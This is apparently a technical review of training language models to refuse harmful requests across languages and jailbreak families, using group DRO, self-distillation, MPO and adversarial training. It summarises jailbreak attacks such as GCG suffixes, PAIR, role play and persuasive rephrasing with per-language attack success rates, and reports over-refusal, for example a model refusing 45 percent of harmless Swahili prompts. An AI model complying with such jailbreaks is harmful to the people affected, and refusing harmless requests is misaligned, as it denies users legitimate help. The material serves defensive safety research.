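| 5 | XLS-R | 114.8 | 92.9 | 71.5 | 29.9 | 36.8 | 23.8 |

Group DRO reduced the worst-language error in six of the ten comparisons but raised the average error in all of them. CTC-DRO had the lowest worst-language error in every comparison and the lowest average error in nine. Its largest reduction in worst-language error in the table was 37.7 percent, for XLS-R on set 5.

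The biggest gains came from additional runs on sets 1 and 2 that used more data where it was available. On set 2, XLS-R's error rate in Cantonese, the worst language, fell by 47.1 percent, from 97.2 to 51.4, and its average error fell by 32.9 percent. These reductions partly reflect a weak baseline. With only one hour of data per language, average-risk training had achieved a Cantonese error rate of 68.8 percent, although the larger dataset drew on more sources and may have been harder.

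Some of the smaller gains may be due to chance. Bartelds and colleagues repeated the runs on sets 1 and 3 with four random seeds. On set 1, XLS-R's worst-language error fell with every seed, by an average of 17.9 points. On set 3, it fell with only two seeds and rose by 1.5 points on average.

The researchers tested removing each change separately only on set 5, where both were necessary. MMS's worst-language error rose from 57.5 percent to 84.6 percent without length-matched batches and to 102.1 percent without smoothing. In a test with 18 languages, CTC-DRO reduced the worst-language error by about 9 percent for both models, while MMS's average error rose slightly.

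Dividing the loss by length increased the error. On set 1, MMS's worst-language error under group DRO rose from 86.6 to 91.5 percent when the researchers divided each loss by the number of frames, and to 170.7 percent when they divided by the number of characters. They suggest that division also shrinks the gradients from long recordings, which contain the most information. This test used the normalized loss both to train the model and to set the group weights. A developer could avoid shrinking the gradients by using the normalized loss only for the weights.

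### Choosing a signal for refusal training

Group weights for refusal training could depend on excess loss, length-normalized loss or attack success rate. Nobody appears to have compared the three in refusal training.

Excess loss is the closest to what group DRO needs, but it depends on a good reference model. A reference trained on average risk may also fit Swahili poorly. If its Swahili loss is 1.6, the excess loss in the example is zero, and Swahili gets no extra weight. If the reference has memorized the Swahili examples, its loss is too low and Swahili gets too much weight. Measuring the reference loss on examples held out of its training would reveal memorization but not a poor fit. The reference model in preference training is unsuitable because it is usually the model before that training, so its loss doesn't show how low the loss could go.

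Length-normalized loss needs no second model, but loss per token depends on the tokenizer, and loss per byte depends on the script. UTF-8, for example, uses one byte for an English letter and three for a Thai one. If the answers are translations of each other, a developer could instead compare the total loss on the same set of answers in each language. This avoids both problems, but the total still includes translation noise and other irreducible loss.

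The attack success rate measures the failure the developer wants to prevent. The model would still train on its usual loss, and the measured rate would only set the group weights. Generating and judging answers takes time, and small samples are noisy. With 100 prompts in a language and a true rate of 10 percent, the standard error is 3 percentage points. The developer would also need to count over-refusals.

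A larger difficulty is that the judge may be less accurate in some languages than in others. Suppose attacks succeed 30 percent of the time in both Thai and Swahili, but the judge detects 95 percent of harmful answers in Thai and only 60 percent in Swahili. If it never labels a safe answer harmful, the measured success rates are 28.5 percent in Thai and 18 percent in Swahili. Group DRO then gives Thai more weight, even though attacks succeed equally often in both languages.

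*Challenges and Recommendations for LLM-as-a-Judge in Multilingual Settings* (2026) reviewed 33 papers that used language models as judges, mostly for tasks other than safety. In 23 of them, researchers had checked the judge against human judgments or known answers in at least one language, but often not in the low-resource ones. When they did check low-resource languages, agreement tended to be lower. One earlier study found that GPT-4 tended to give higher scores than people did, especially in lower-resource languages and non-Latin scripts. Such a bias could hide harmful answers in a safety test.

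The evidence on safety judges is less uniform. Vij and colleagues, working with government AI institutes in several countries, found that one judge disagreed with human reviewers on 18.9 percent of answers in Japanese, 15.0 percent in Telugu and 8.3 percent in French, but on no more than 5 percent in Swahili. The amount of text available in a language therefore doesn't reliably predict the judge's accuracy. The most common cause of disagreement was the judge accepting answers that opened with a warning and then gave harmful information. In *When Safety Speaks a Language* (2026), a majority vote of several judges agreed with human labels about 94 percent of the time on average across languages, but this average could also hide low agreement in one language.

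Judges also need a rule for incoherent answers. The judging prompt in *When Safety Speaks a Language* counts them as safe, whereas *AfriGuard* (2026), a study of safety in African languages, does not accept incoherence as evidence of safety. The choice can change the attack success rate considerably. In *Response-Based Knowledge Distillation for Multilingual Jailbreak Prevention Unwittingly Compromises Safety* (2026), GPT-4o judged a Llama 3 model's answers to harmful Swahili prompts and labeled 88 safe, 129 unsafe and 94 invalid. The attack success rate is 41 percent if the invalid answers count as safe and 59 percent if they are excluded. In English, where no answers were invalid, it is 3 percent under either rule.

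A developer can partly correct for a weak judge by having people label a sample of answers in each language. In the Swahili example, dividing the measured 18 percent by the detection rate of 60 percent recovers the true rate of 30 percent. If the sample contains only 50 harmful answers, however, the detection rate has a standard error of about 7 points, so the corrected rate could easily be from 27 to 34 percent. The sample also has to include answers that the judge marked as safe, because the missed failures are among them.

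## Languages as groups in refusal training

No study appears to have directly tested group DRO with languages as the groups in refusal training, but researchers have tried several other ways to make models refuse harmful requests in many languages. Some of these studies report results for each language separately. Those results help show when a language where the model does poorly needs more weight in training and when it needs something else.

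### What a direct test would involve

A direct test would use the same harmful prompts in every language, so that no language looks weak just because its prompts are harder to refuse. Each harmful prompt would need a harmless counterpart with similar wording. Yoon and colleagues found weaker protection in most of the languages other than English, in addition to the greater loss of helpfulness described earlier, and refusing more often would fix only the weaker protection. All translations of a prompt should go into the same set, either training or test. Otherwise a model could pass the Swahili test partly because it had memorized the English version.

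Splitting each of ten languages into harmful and harmless prompts gives 20 groups. Since losses are hard to compare between languages, researchers could base the group weights on the rates of harmful answers and over-refusals on validation prompts. With 200 prompts per group, measuring these rates once would take 4,000 answers. Training would also need a regularizer, such as a limit of two or three passes through the data, and the researchers would have to repeat the comparison at several regularization strengths.

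Group DRO would have to beat both average-risk training and equal sampling of the languages when all three methods use the same number of training steps. A third baseline could fix each language's weight at its average over the group DRO run. If this baseline did as well as group DRO, the benefit would come from the mixture of languages rather than from adjusting the mixture during training.

The main result would be the attack success rate and over-refusal rate in the language with the highest attack success rate. Using the same prompts to pick that language and measure its attack success rate exaggerates the rate. If ten languages all had a true rate of 10 percent and each had its own 315 test prompts, the highest measured rate would be about 12.6 percent on average. Researchers could avoid this by using half the prompts to pick the language and the other half to measure its rate.

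### A lower average with the same worst language

*Multilingual Safety Alignment via Self-Distillation* (Qin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compared safety methods on four small open models. The training prompts were in English, Chinese, Arabic and Bengali, and the test used all ten MultiJail languages. For ordinary fine-tuning, GPT-4o wrote a safe answer to each prompt in the prompt's language.

Their own method, multilingual self-distillation, needs no written answers. It uses two copies of the same model. The teacher copy sees a harmful prompt in Bengali, for example, together with the English version and an instruction to reason in English and answer in Bengali. The student copy sees only the Bengali prompt. Training moves the student's probabilities for each next token closer to the teacher's, while the teacher stays fixed. The teacher writes the answers used for this comparison in the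 off-policy version, and the student writes them in the on-policy version.

The table gives attack success rates for the model Qwen-3-8B, in percent:

| Language | In training data | Untreated | Ordinary fine-tuning | Self-distillation, off-policy | Self-distillation, on-policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | yes | 13.65 | 4.44 | 0.63 | 0.95 |
| Chinese | yes | 6.35 | 2.54 | 0.95 | 0.32 |
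| Arabic | yes | 12.70 | 3.81 | 1.90 | 3.81 |
| Bengali | yes | 22.22 | 8.89 | 4.76 | 3.81 |
| Italian | no | 13.97 | 6.03 | 1.59 | 1.90 |
| Vietnamese | no | 10.48 | 4.76 | 2.22 | 0.95 |
| Korean | no | 13.33 | 5.71 | 2.86 | 2.22 |
| Thai | no | 9.52 | 2.54 | 2.86 | 1.90 |
| Javanese | no | 19.68 | 35.87 | 17.46 | 16.83 |
| Swahili | no | 94.92 | 96.19 | 63.81 | 67.62 |
| Average | | 21.68 | 17.08 | 9.90 | 10.04 |

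Ordinary fine-tuning lowered the average by 4.6 points, but Swahili did not improve and Javanese got much worse. Group DRO could not have corrected this with the same data, which had no Swahili or Javanese examples to upweight. Among the four training languages, it would probably have given more weight to Bengali, where attack success fell by 13 points without group weights.

In Javanese, the number of successful attacks rose from 62 to 113 out of 315. On a second test, with 500 questions from the safety dataset PKU-SafeRLHF, the Javanese rate fell from 18.0 to 16.6 percent, so the increase may depend on the choice of prompts.

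The Swahili figures are harder to interpret because Qin and colleagues count incoherent and irrelevant answers as successful attacks. After off-policy self-distillation, the attack success rate was 63.81 percent, but only 6.67 percent of all answers were harmful, while 57.14 percent were incoherent or irrelevant. They publish this breakdown only for their own method, so we don't know how many of the untreated and fine-tuned models' answers were harmful. In one published example, the untreated model misread a Swahili question about prostitution as one about money for a wedding, and then kept repeating a single phrase.

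Which language is worst can therefore depend on whether incoherent answers count as failures. Qin and colleagues report that such answers were negligible outside Swahili, so most of the 17.46 percent failure rate in Javanese after off-policy training should come from harmful answers. Group weights based on all failures would give Swahili more weight than Javanese, while weights based only on harmful answers would do the reverse.

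The other three models show how much the result depends on the model. Each entry in the next table names the worst language and its attack success rate, with the ten-language average in parentheses:

| Model | Untreated | Ordinary fine-tuning | Self-distillation, on-policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-7B | Swahili 99.1 (20.3) | Swahili 98.7 (15.6) | Swahili 33.3 (5.9) |
| Qwen-3-8B | Swahili 94.9 (21.7) | Swahili 96.2 (17.1) | Swahili 67.6 (10.0) |
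| Llama-2-7B | Thai 51.4 (22.0) | Thai 95.9 (26.0) | Thai 7.6 (2.5) |
| Llama-3-8B | Swahili 69.5 (21.2) | Swahili 50.8 (8.5) | Javanese 5.1 (2.0) |

Fine-tuning Llama 2 on safe answers nearly doubled the rate in Thai and tripled it in Swahili, from 32.1 to 94.9 percent. It also damaged the Llama models more generally. Llama 3's score on a multilingual four-choice knowledge test fell from 48.2 to 17.7 percent, which is worse than guessing. These fine-tuned models are therefore a weak baseline, and gentler fine-tuning might have done better in the weak languages too. Self-distillation left the knowledge scores almost unchanged.

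Llama 3 appears to have been able to refuse in Swahili before self-distillation. Adding the English version of the prompt and an instruction to reason in English reduced its average attack success rate from 21.21 to 3.75 percent without further training. Self-distillation then taught the model to refuse without these additions.

Copying ready-made refusals worked less well. When Qin and colleagues gave the teacher a correct refusal instead of the English prompt and reasoning instruction, Llama 3's average attack success rate after training was 11.55 percent, compared with 2.03 percent, and its knowledge score dropped to 18.6. *Response-Based Knowledge Distillation for Multilingual Jailbreak Prevention Unwittingly Compromises Safety* also found that training a model on another model's refusals can make it less safe. If training on the refusals makes a model less safe, giving them more weight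 in one language would do more harm in that language.

Self-distillation also uses weights, but they apply to single tokens instead of languages. A token's weight is the teacher's certainty multiplied by one minus the probability the student gives to the teacher's preferred token. If the teacher's certainty is 0.9 and the student gives that token a probability of 20 percent, the weight is 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72. If the teacher's certainty is 0.1, the weight is 0.08. The student's mistakes therefore have little effect when the teacher is unsure, which keeps training from fitting unpredictable differences. Adding the weights lowered average attack success from 11.09 to 10.04 percent on Qwen-3 and from 3.33 to 2.03 percent on Llama 3, so most of the improvement came from the distillation itself.

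### Copying the strongest language

Another method sets a target for each language instead of giving the weakest one more weight. Zhao, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *MPO*, start with a harmful prompt, a safe answer y_w and an unsafe answer y_l. They measure how strongly a model π prefers the safe answer with the reward gap,

gap = log π(y_w) / |y_w| − log π(y_l) / |y_l|

where |y| is the number of tokens in an answer. On 100 prompts, Llama 3.1's average gap was 1.58 in English, 0.60 in Arabic and 0.05 in Swahili. The attack success rates were 9, 15 and 57 percent.

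MPO trains each of the other languages to copy the gap of the model's strongest language, usually English. The loss for a pair of answers is

(β × gap in the target language − gap in English)²

The English gap is measured on the English version of the same pair using a frozen copy of the original model, and β is a constant. A second term in the loss keeps the model's internal representations of the English prompts close to those of the original model.

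This loss also pushes harder on weak languages, but much less sharply than group DRO. With β = 1, the initial difference from English is 1.53 in Swahili and 0.98 in Arabic, so the Swahili examples push about 1.6 times as hard. The push weakens as a language approaches the English gap and stops when it matches it. If group DRO used the same two differences as losses, with a step size of 1, Swahili would have 1.7 times Arabic's weight after one update and, if the losses didn't change, about 245 times after ten.

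Zhao and colleagues trained on 100 pairs of answers in each of seven languages, using Google Translate for all but the English ones. On six languages of MultiJail, they found these attack success rates, in percent:

| Method | Llama 3.1: average | Llama 3.1: worst | Gemma 2: average | Gemma 2: worst |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untreated | 31.91 | Korean 52.38 | 10.95 | Bengali 20.32 |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 22.28 | Swahili 39.37 | 10.11 | Bengali 23.17 |
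| DPO | 14.65 | Swahili 37.14 | 10.64 | Bengali 23.82 |
| ORPO (preference training without a reference model) | 11.48 | Swahili 21.27 | 8.78 | Bengali 17.14 |
| MPO | 5.98 | Bengali 12.38 | 6.77 | Bengali 16.51 |

Swahili had as many training pairs as every other language, yet ordinary fine-tuning raised its rate on Llama 3.1 from 37.78 to 39.37 percent while lowering the average by almost 10 points. Group DRO is meant to address this kind of uneven improvement. On a different set of harmful prompts, however, the same fine-tuning cut the Swahili rate from 48.56 to 17.27 percent, so a developer who chose group weights from the first test alone might overestimate the problem.

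Copying works only if the reference language is safe. When Zhao and colleagues replaced the English gap with the Arabic one, average attack success on Llama 3.1 was 16.99 percent. It was 44.50 percent with the Swahili gap and 58.20 percent with the Bengali gap, both worse than with no training. This would be a problem for the models described earlier that are weakest in English, whereas group DRO doesn't require knowing in advance which language is strongest.

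The choice of regularizer also made a large difference. Replacing the term for internal representations with a Kullback–Leibler penalty raised average attack success to 42.06 percent and the Swahili rate to 75.87 percent. This fits the concern that such a penalty limits change in the languages that need it most. Without any term to protect English, the average fell to 4.87 percent, but the Swahili rate was slightly worse at 13.33 percent, and the score on a test of general conversation dropped from 5.25 to 4.86 out of 10. Removing the division by answer length raised average attack success to 45.13 percent.

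A later test casts doubt on how much MPO reduces harmful answers. Neuwinger and colleagues tested a public MPO version of Llama 3.1 on the nine non-English languages of MultiJail and found an average attack success rate of 3.9 percent, compared with 3.3 percent without MPO. Their judge counts only unsafe compliance as a successful attack, whereas Zhao and colleagues count everything except a meaningful refusal. MPO may have worked mainly by turning irrelevant or incoherent answers into refusals. That would still be an improvement for users, but it would not make the model less likely to help with a harmful request.

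### Different mixtures of twelve languages

The simplest way to change the influence of a language is to change how much of it the training data contain. Krasnodębska, Kusa and Lipani (2026), in *Multilingual Refusal Alignment for Safer Large Language Models*, compared four mixtures of European languages. They started from versions of Llama 3.1 whose refusals other developers had removed, and restored the refusals with DPO. The test had 1,400 harmful prompts per language. The table gives attack success rates in percent for the models with 8 billion and 70 billion parameters:

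| Training languages | Examples | 8B: average | 8B: worst | 70B: average | 70B: worst |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All twelve, equally | 34,668 | 3.52 | Slovak 9.23 | 0.47 | Slovenian 1.47 |
| Six high-resource languages | 17,334 | 3.20 | Lithuanian 5.67 | 2.89 | Slovenian 11.14 |
| English only | 2,889 | 2.52 | Latvian 6.16 | 5.12 | Slovenian 19.80 |
| All except English | 31,779 | 2.13 | Latvian 5.34 | 2.01 | Polish 8.25 |

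Krasnodębska and colleagues call the balanced mixture the best for both models, but their figures support this only for the larger one. On the smaller model, the balanced mixture had the highest average rate and the highest worst-language rate of the four.

The English-only run had only a twelfth as many examples as the balanced run, so the larger model's 19.80 percent in Slovenian could come from too little data rather than from a lack of other languages. The run without English is a fairer comparison because it had 92 percent as much data as the balanced run. Its Polish rate was 8.25 percent, compared with 0.55 percent for the balanced run, even though both used the same number of Polish examples. Each mixture has only one result, so some of this difference may be due to chance.

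The smaller model's low attack success rates partly hide a different failure. After English-only training, the model often stopped answering in the language of the prompt. The share of answers in the right language dropped by nearly 40 percent in German, Czech, Slovak and Slovenian. A refusal in English protects a Slovak user from harmful content but serves them poorly, and attack success rates don't measure this.

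In another set of runs, Krasnodębska and colleagues trained the smaller model on one language at a time, with 2,889 examples each. Some weak languages benefited more from English examples than from their own:

| Test language | Attack success after training on that language | Attack success after training on English |
|---|---|---|
| Latvian | 8.07% | 6.16% |
| Lithuanian | 4.96% | 3.41% |
| Slovak | 5.00% | 3.63% |
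| Slovenian | 1.57% | 2.09% |

If Latvian has the highest loss, group DRO gives more weight to Latvian examples. This lowers the training loss in Latvian, but English examples may do more to make the model refuse new Latvian prompts. Training on Latvian data could also leave the model less safe in other languages than training on other data would, since the model trained only on Latvian had an attack success rate of 35 percent in English. The comparison is less clear because the English-trained model switched languages, but a developer should still test whether a weak language improves more with its own data or with data from a stronger one.

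All the training prompts in this study were harmful, and the preferred answer was always a refusal. Krasnodębska and colleagues tested general knowledge and fluency afterward, but not over-refusal. Neuwinger and colleagues ran MultiJail on a public model from the study and found an average attack success rate of 0.0 percent, the same score a model would get by refusing every request.

### Balanced data in 44 languages

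Neuwinger and colleagues built a dataset, MSAFETEMP, that addresses this problem. A language model replaces the dangerous words in an English prompt with labeled blanks, translates the rest, and then fills the blanks with harmful words for one version and harmless words for another. Other models check the results. The training data cover 44 languages, with nearly the same number of templates in each, and the test covers 60.

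They fine-tuned several models on these data for one pass and followed this with preference training. The next table gives attack success rates, in percent, for translated prompts:

| Model | Average before | Average after | Worst language before | Worst language after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apertus-8B | 10.3 | 1.4 | Amharic 31.8 | Zulu 9.7 |
| Olmo-3-7B | 21.5 | 2.9 | Korean 38.6 | Amharic 23.1 |
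| Llama-3.1-8B | 15.9 | 2.0 | Nepali 30.9 | Zulu 6.4 |

All three models improved in their worst language when trained without group weights. After training, Apertus and Llama were weakest in Zulu, which was not in the training data, so reweighting those data could not have targeted it directly.

Olmo's result in Amharic is more puzzling. Amharic was one of the training languages, but Olmo's attack success rate in it rose from 5.8 to 23.1 percent while the average fell by almost 19 points. Training on the same corpus reduced the Amharic rate to 1.3 percent for Apertus and 3.6 percent for Llama, so the data alone can't be the cause. At least one of the results in Olmo's average rests on fewer than 30 scorable answers, and the Amharic rate would need checking before a developer acted on it. If the increase is real, it is a clear case of balanced data failing to improve safety in every training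 language.

Olmo's apparent success in Swahili came at a high price, as the over-refusal rates show:

| Model | Swahili attack success: before | After | Swahili over-refusal: before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apertus-8B | 13.9% | 1.4% | 7.1% | 10.5% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 20.3% | 1.0% | 0.3% | 45.1% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 16.8% | 2.6% | 5.8% | 5.6% |

The over-refusal rates are probably too high, because human reviewers agreed with only 65 percent of the harmless labels they checked. But the labels were the same before and after training, so they don't explain the increase in Olmo's over-refusal rate. Swahili would look solved for Olmo if group weights were based only on attack success, but it would be one of the worst languages if they also counted over-refusals.

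The preference training implicitly reweighted the languages. Neuwinger and colleagues sampled three answers to each harmful prompt and kept the prompt only if the model had refused at least once and complied at least once. If a model complies with probability p, the chance of keeping the prompt is 3p(1 − p). That is 14 percent when p is 5 percent and 75 percent when p is 50 percent, so a moderately weak language gets more training pairs than a safe one. But the chance falls back to 14 percent when p is 95 percent, so the weakest languages would supply as few pairs as the safest, for the same reason that reinforcement learning gets no signal from a prompt on which every attempt fails.

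### When extra weight can help

Group weights are most likely to help when a model can understand and write a language, has enough varied examples in it, and still does worse there after equal sampling. Swahili partly fits this description in the Llama 3.1 experiment by Zhao and colleagues. It had as many pairs as the other languages and did not improve with ordinary fine-tuning, but MPO lowered its rate to 10.79 percent using the same pairs, so the data evidently contained useful information that ordinary fine-tuning did not exploit. We don't know whether group DRO would have exploited it, and 100 pairs are few enough for a model to memorize.

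Before training, a developer can check whether the model lacks the ability by showing it a harmful prompt in the weak language together with an English translation, as Qin and colleagues do with their teacher model. If the model refuses in the weak language, it already has the ability, and self-distillation or more weight on that language might train it to refuse without the translation. If it still fails to refuse, the group weights are probably not the problem.

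Group weights would be unlikely to solve problems like Qwen-3's incoherent Swahili. Refusals contain a narrow range of sentences, so giving them more weight might teach the model to recite a refusal in Swahili without understanding the question. It would first need training on ordinary Swahili text and conversations. Until then, translation may serve users better. Krasnodębska and colleagues found that their 8-billion-parameter models gave more fluent and correct answers in low-resource languages when another model translated the prompt into English and the answer back. The 70-billion-parameter models gained little from this.

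Too little data is a separate problem. Suppose a language has 100 examples and group DRO raises its share of each 64-example batch to half. Training goes through all 100 examples about every three steps, or 320 times in 1,000 steps, and the model will probably memorize them. Collecting more prompts would help more than raising the weight further. Self-distillation makes this cheaper because it needs translated prompts but no written answers. Generating those answers for ordinary fine-tuning cost about $650 in the experiments of Qin and colleagues. Self-distillation still depends on good translations and on a model that already refuses reliably in at least one language.

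## Attack families and modalities as groups

The worst-group loss is a more realistic target for attack families than for languages, because attackers shift toward the families the model handles worst. If role play succeeds 30 percent of the time and rewording 3 percent, attackers who share their results will soon use mostly role play. Most people, by contrast, write in the languages they know, whether or not the model is safe in them. But attackers can also invent new families, and group DRO gives no guarantee for those.

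Attack families also differ in how much work it takes to produce training examples. *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (2026) distinguishes human-written prompts, prompts that transform or obscure a harmful request, and prompts found by an optimization program. A developer can collect human-written prompts once, but has to rerun the optimization program as training changes the model.

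### The worst family and the any-attack rate

Group DRO tries to lower the loss on the worst family. The matching test result is the worst-family rate, the highest attack success rate of any single family. An attacker who can try several families on the same request may do better than that. The any-attack rate captures this by counting a request as broken if at least one attack succeeds on it. If s(i, a) is 1 when attack a succeeds on request i and 0 otherwise, the two rates for n requests are

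worst-family rate = max over a of (1/n) Σ_i s(i, a)

any-attack rate = (1/n) Σ_i max over a of s(i, a)

The any-attack rate is at least the worst-family rate and at most the sum of all the families' rates. The less the families overlap, the closer it is to the sum. If three families each succeed on 10 requests out of 100, the any-attack rate is 10 percent when they all succeed on the same requests and 30 percent when they succeed on entirely different ones.

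Lowering the worst-family rate can raise the any-attack rate. Suppose role play breaks 40 requests out of 100 and rewording breaks 10 of the same 40, so the worst-family rate and the any-attack rate are both 40 percent. After training that concentrates on role play, role play breaks 25 requests and rewording breaks 20 others. The worst-family rate has fallen to 25 percent, but the any-attack rate has risen to 45 percent.

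Repeated attempts with a single attack raise the same issue. *Reducing the Safety Tax in LLM Safety Alignment with On-Policy Self-Distillation* (2026) reports both the mean success rate over all attempts and the share of requests that at least one attempt breaks. With human-written jailbreak templates, its training method made many vulnerable requests resistant to every template tested, although the mean success rate barely changed.

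The any-attack rate is the better measure for a determined attacker who wants one particular answer. The worst-family rate is better when a template spreads online and people copy it without trying alternatives. Adding attacks to a test can raise the any-attack rate but can't lower it, so the rate is comparable only between models tested on the same attacks.

### Earlier work on image classifiers

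Researchers studied the same problem in image classifiers, which can mislabel an image after changes too small for a person to notice. Some attacks change every pixel slightly, some change a few pixels a lot, and others rotate or shift the image. *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations* (Tramèr and Boneh, 2019) compares two ways to train against several types of attack. The "avg" strategy trains on the altered images from every type, while the "max" strategy trains only on the altered version of each image that the classifier handles worst.

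Neither is the same as group DRO. If ℓ(i, a) is the loss on image i under attack type a, the three objectives are:

| Training | What it minimizes | Matching test measure |
|---|---|---|
| "avg" | mean over i and a of ℓ(i, a) | average success rate of the attack types |
| "max" | mean over i of [ max over a of ℓ(i, a) ] | any-attack rate |
| Group DRO | max over a of [ mean over i of ℓ(i, a) ] | worst-family rate |

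Suppose two images have losses of 2.0 and 0.2 under one attack type, and 0.4 and 1.0 under another. The "avg" objective, the mean of all four losses, is 0.9. The group DRO objective, the larger of the two attack types' mean losses, is 1.1. The "max" objective, the mean of each image's highest loss, is 1.5. A developer who cares about the any-attack rate should therefore consider using the highest loss for each request instead of the highest mean loss among attack families.

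Robustness to one type of attack may conflict with robustness to another. Tramèr and Boneh constructed a classification task with one strong feature and many weak ones. An attack that makes one large change can reverse the strong feature, and an attack that makes many tiny changes can reverse all the weak ones. They proved that every classifier on this task has an average error of at least 50 percent over the two attacks, no better than always giving the same answer. If two jailbreak families conflicted in this way, no group weights could protect a model against both.

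The conflict was milder on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs. Classifiers trained against one attack type reached 71.0 and 66.2 percent accuracy against the type they were trained on, so a single classifier could have resisted both attacks on at most 66.2 percent of images. The "max" classifier achieved 61.1 percent and the "avg" classifier 59.4. Both reached 100 percent accuracy on the training data, which may explain why the choice of objective mattered so little.

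Maini, Wong and Kolter (2019), in *Adversarial Robustness Against the Union of Multiple Perturbation Models*, compared the strategies on three attack types. The table gives accuracy in percent, so higher is better. MNIST is a set of handwritten digits:

| Dataset | Training | Worst single type | All types together |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | "avg" | 39.2 | 34.9 |
| MNIST | "max" | 51.0 | 42.1 |
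| MNIST | Multi steepest descent | 62.7 | 58.4 |
| CIFAR-10 | "avg" | 42.5 | 40.6 |
| CIFAR-10 | "max" | 39.4 | 34.9 |
| CIFAR-10 | Multi steepest descent | 48.0 | 47.0 |

On CIFAR-10, the "max" strategy did worse than "avg" on the measure it was meant to improve. Maini and colleagues attribute this to "max" running a separate attack of each type to find the worst image. Their method, multi steepest descent, builds a single altered image by trying a small change of every type at each step and keeping the one that raises the loss most. It was also easier to tune than "max". On MNIST, about 40 percent of the settings they tried for it gave more than 50 percent accuracy against a smaller set of attacks, whereas only 10 percent of the settings for "max" gave more than 40 percent.

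Worst-case training depends on finding attacks that are close to the worst. If the role-play prompts in a refusal dataset are weak, role play will look safe and group DRO will give it little weight.

Attackers can also combine attack types. Tramèr and Boneh found that accuracy on MNIST was 83.8 percent when the attacker had to choose between small rotations and small changes to every pixel, but fell to 62.6 percent when the attacker could mix them. A language model that resists role play and rewording separately may likewise fail when a prompt uses both.

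### MixAT and the changing worst family

Training a language model against one attack family often leaves it open to others. Dékány, Balauca and colleagues (2025) tested this in *MixAT* on the small model Zephyr-7B. Training on optimized suffixes lowered the success rate of GCG, a suffix attack, from 85 to 0 percent, but persuasive rephrasings still succeeded 65 percent of the time. Training on the rephrasings lowered their success rate from 87.5 to 2.5 percent, but GCG still succeeded 55 percent of the time. After either kind of training, at least one of the tested attacks succeeded on 77.5 percent of harmful requests.

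Many defenses alter embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent tokens inside the model, instead of searching for prompts. This is faster, but the altered embeddings usually don't correspond to any real text. In half of its training batches, MixAT rephrases harmful requests with one of 40 persuasion strategies and then alters the embeddings. In the other half, it alters the embeddings of the original requests. Training makes the harmful answer less likely and a refusal more likely, and includes ordinary conversations to preserve helpfulness. MixAT is not group DRO because the shares of the two batch types are fixed.

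The next table shows the results for Llama 3 8B on 40 harmful requests, each tested plainly and with six attacks. PAIR uses another language model to revise the prompt until it works:

| Training | Worst family | Any-attack rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | human-written jailbreaks, 82.5% | 90.0% |
| Altered embeddings only | PAIR, 70.0% | 82.5% |
| Rephrasings only | GCG, 52.5% | 70.0% |
| Both, in separate batches | PAIR, 25.0% | 37.5% |
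| MixAT | GCG, 22.5% | 25.0% |
| MixAT with some GCG suffixes | PAIR, 7.5% | 15.0% |

The worst family changes from one defense to the next, and adaptive group weights could follow that kind of shift. However, the last any-attack rate is based on only 40 requests, six of which were broken. Adding the suffixes raised training time on one processor from 1 hour 40 minutes to 12 hours 50 minutes, so giving more weight to an optimization-based family can make training much slower.

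Training also has to generate new attacks as the model changes. When Dékány and colleagues prepared all MixAT attacks on the original Llama model instead of generating them during training, the any-attack success rate rose from 25 to 52.5 percent. Group DRO on a fixed collection of jailbreaks would have the same weakness, because its group weights could reflect only the model's performance on old attacks.

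### Distributional Adversarial Training

Hu, Dornbusch and colleagues (2026) argue in *Closing the Distribution Gap in Adversarial Training for LLMs* that earlier defenses train on too narrow a range of prompts. A model may resist an elaborate attack but answer the same request when it is rephrased in the past tense. Their method, Distributional Adversarial Training (DAT), generates a wider range of prompts and then alters each prompt's embeddings.

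The prompts come from a diffusion language model, which can fill in missing text anywhere in a passage, so it can take an answer and propose prompts that might lead to that answer. For the bookshop's chatbot, the model could take the answer "The gardener did it" and propose "Summarize the last chapter" or "Which character goes to prison?"

For each harmful request in the training set, Hu and colleagues generated 1,000 prompts, tried them on the model they wanted to protect, and kept the 16 that worked best. This gave 1,600 prompts. Training then minimizes

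mean over (x, y) of [ max over δ of L(x + δ, y) ] + λ × D

L(x + δ, y) = log π(y | x + δ) − log π(r | x + δ)

x is a generated prompt, y is the harmful answer, r is a refusal and δ is the change to the embeddings. L is high when the model prefers the harmful answer to the refusal. The maximization finds a change that makes the model most likely to comply, and training then lowers the loss under that change. D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence from the original model on ordinary conversations, and λ sets its weight.

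DAT takes the maximum over changes to a single prompt. Its outer objective is still an average, with no groups or group weights, so DAT widens the coverage of the training data but doesn't train for the worst attack family.

Hu and colleagues also prove a bound on the error from using generated prompts. It depends on the distance ε between the distributions of real and generated prompts, which is 0 if they are identical and 1 if they don't overlap. If the absolute value of the loss is at most M, the average losses on real and generated prompts differ by at most 2Mε. With M = 5 and ε = 0.1, the difference is at most 1.0. They assume that ε is small but don't show it.

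They tested the method on 100 harmful requests from a different dataset. Best-of-N tries many random variations of a prompt, and Inpainting uses a diffusion model to generate prompts. The last column gives compliance on XSTest, a test of over-refusal, where higher is better. All figures are percentages:

| Model and training | GCG | PAIR | Best-of-N | Plain request | Inpainting | Any attack | XSTest |
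|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B, untreated | 39 | 30 | 99 | 33 | 98 | 100 | 66.0 |
| Altered embeddings (CAT) | 4 | 13 | 0 | 0 | 88 | 88 | 46.4 |
| Altered internal layers (LAT) | 9 | 15 | 0 | 1 | 94 | 94 | 44.4 |
| Circuit breakers | 3 | 9 | 56 | 13 | 92 | 94 | 67.2 |
| MixAT with GCG | 4 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 77 | 77 | 45.6 |
| Generated prompts only | 20 | 13 | 88 | 4 | 23 | 88 | 53.6 |
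| DAT | 8 | 8 | 0 | 2 | 32 | 36 | 46.4 |
| Qwen2.5 14B, untreated | 92 | 45 | 98 | 27 | 99 | 100 | 74.8 |
| Altered embeddings (CAT) | 9 | 14 | 11 | 0 | 92 | 93 | 54.4 |
| MixAT with GCG | 5 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 75 | 75 | 38.8 |
| DAT | 5 | 0 | 2 | 1 | 14 | 18 | 46.4 |

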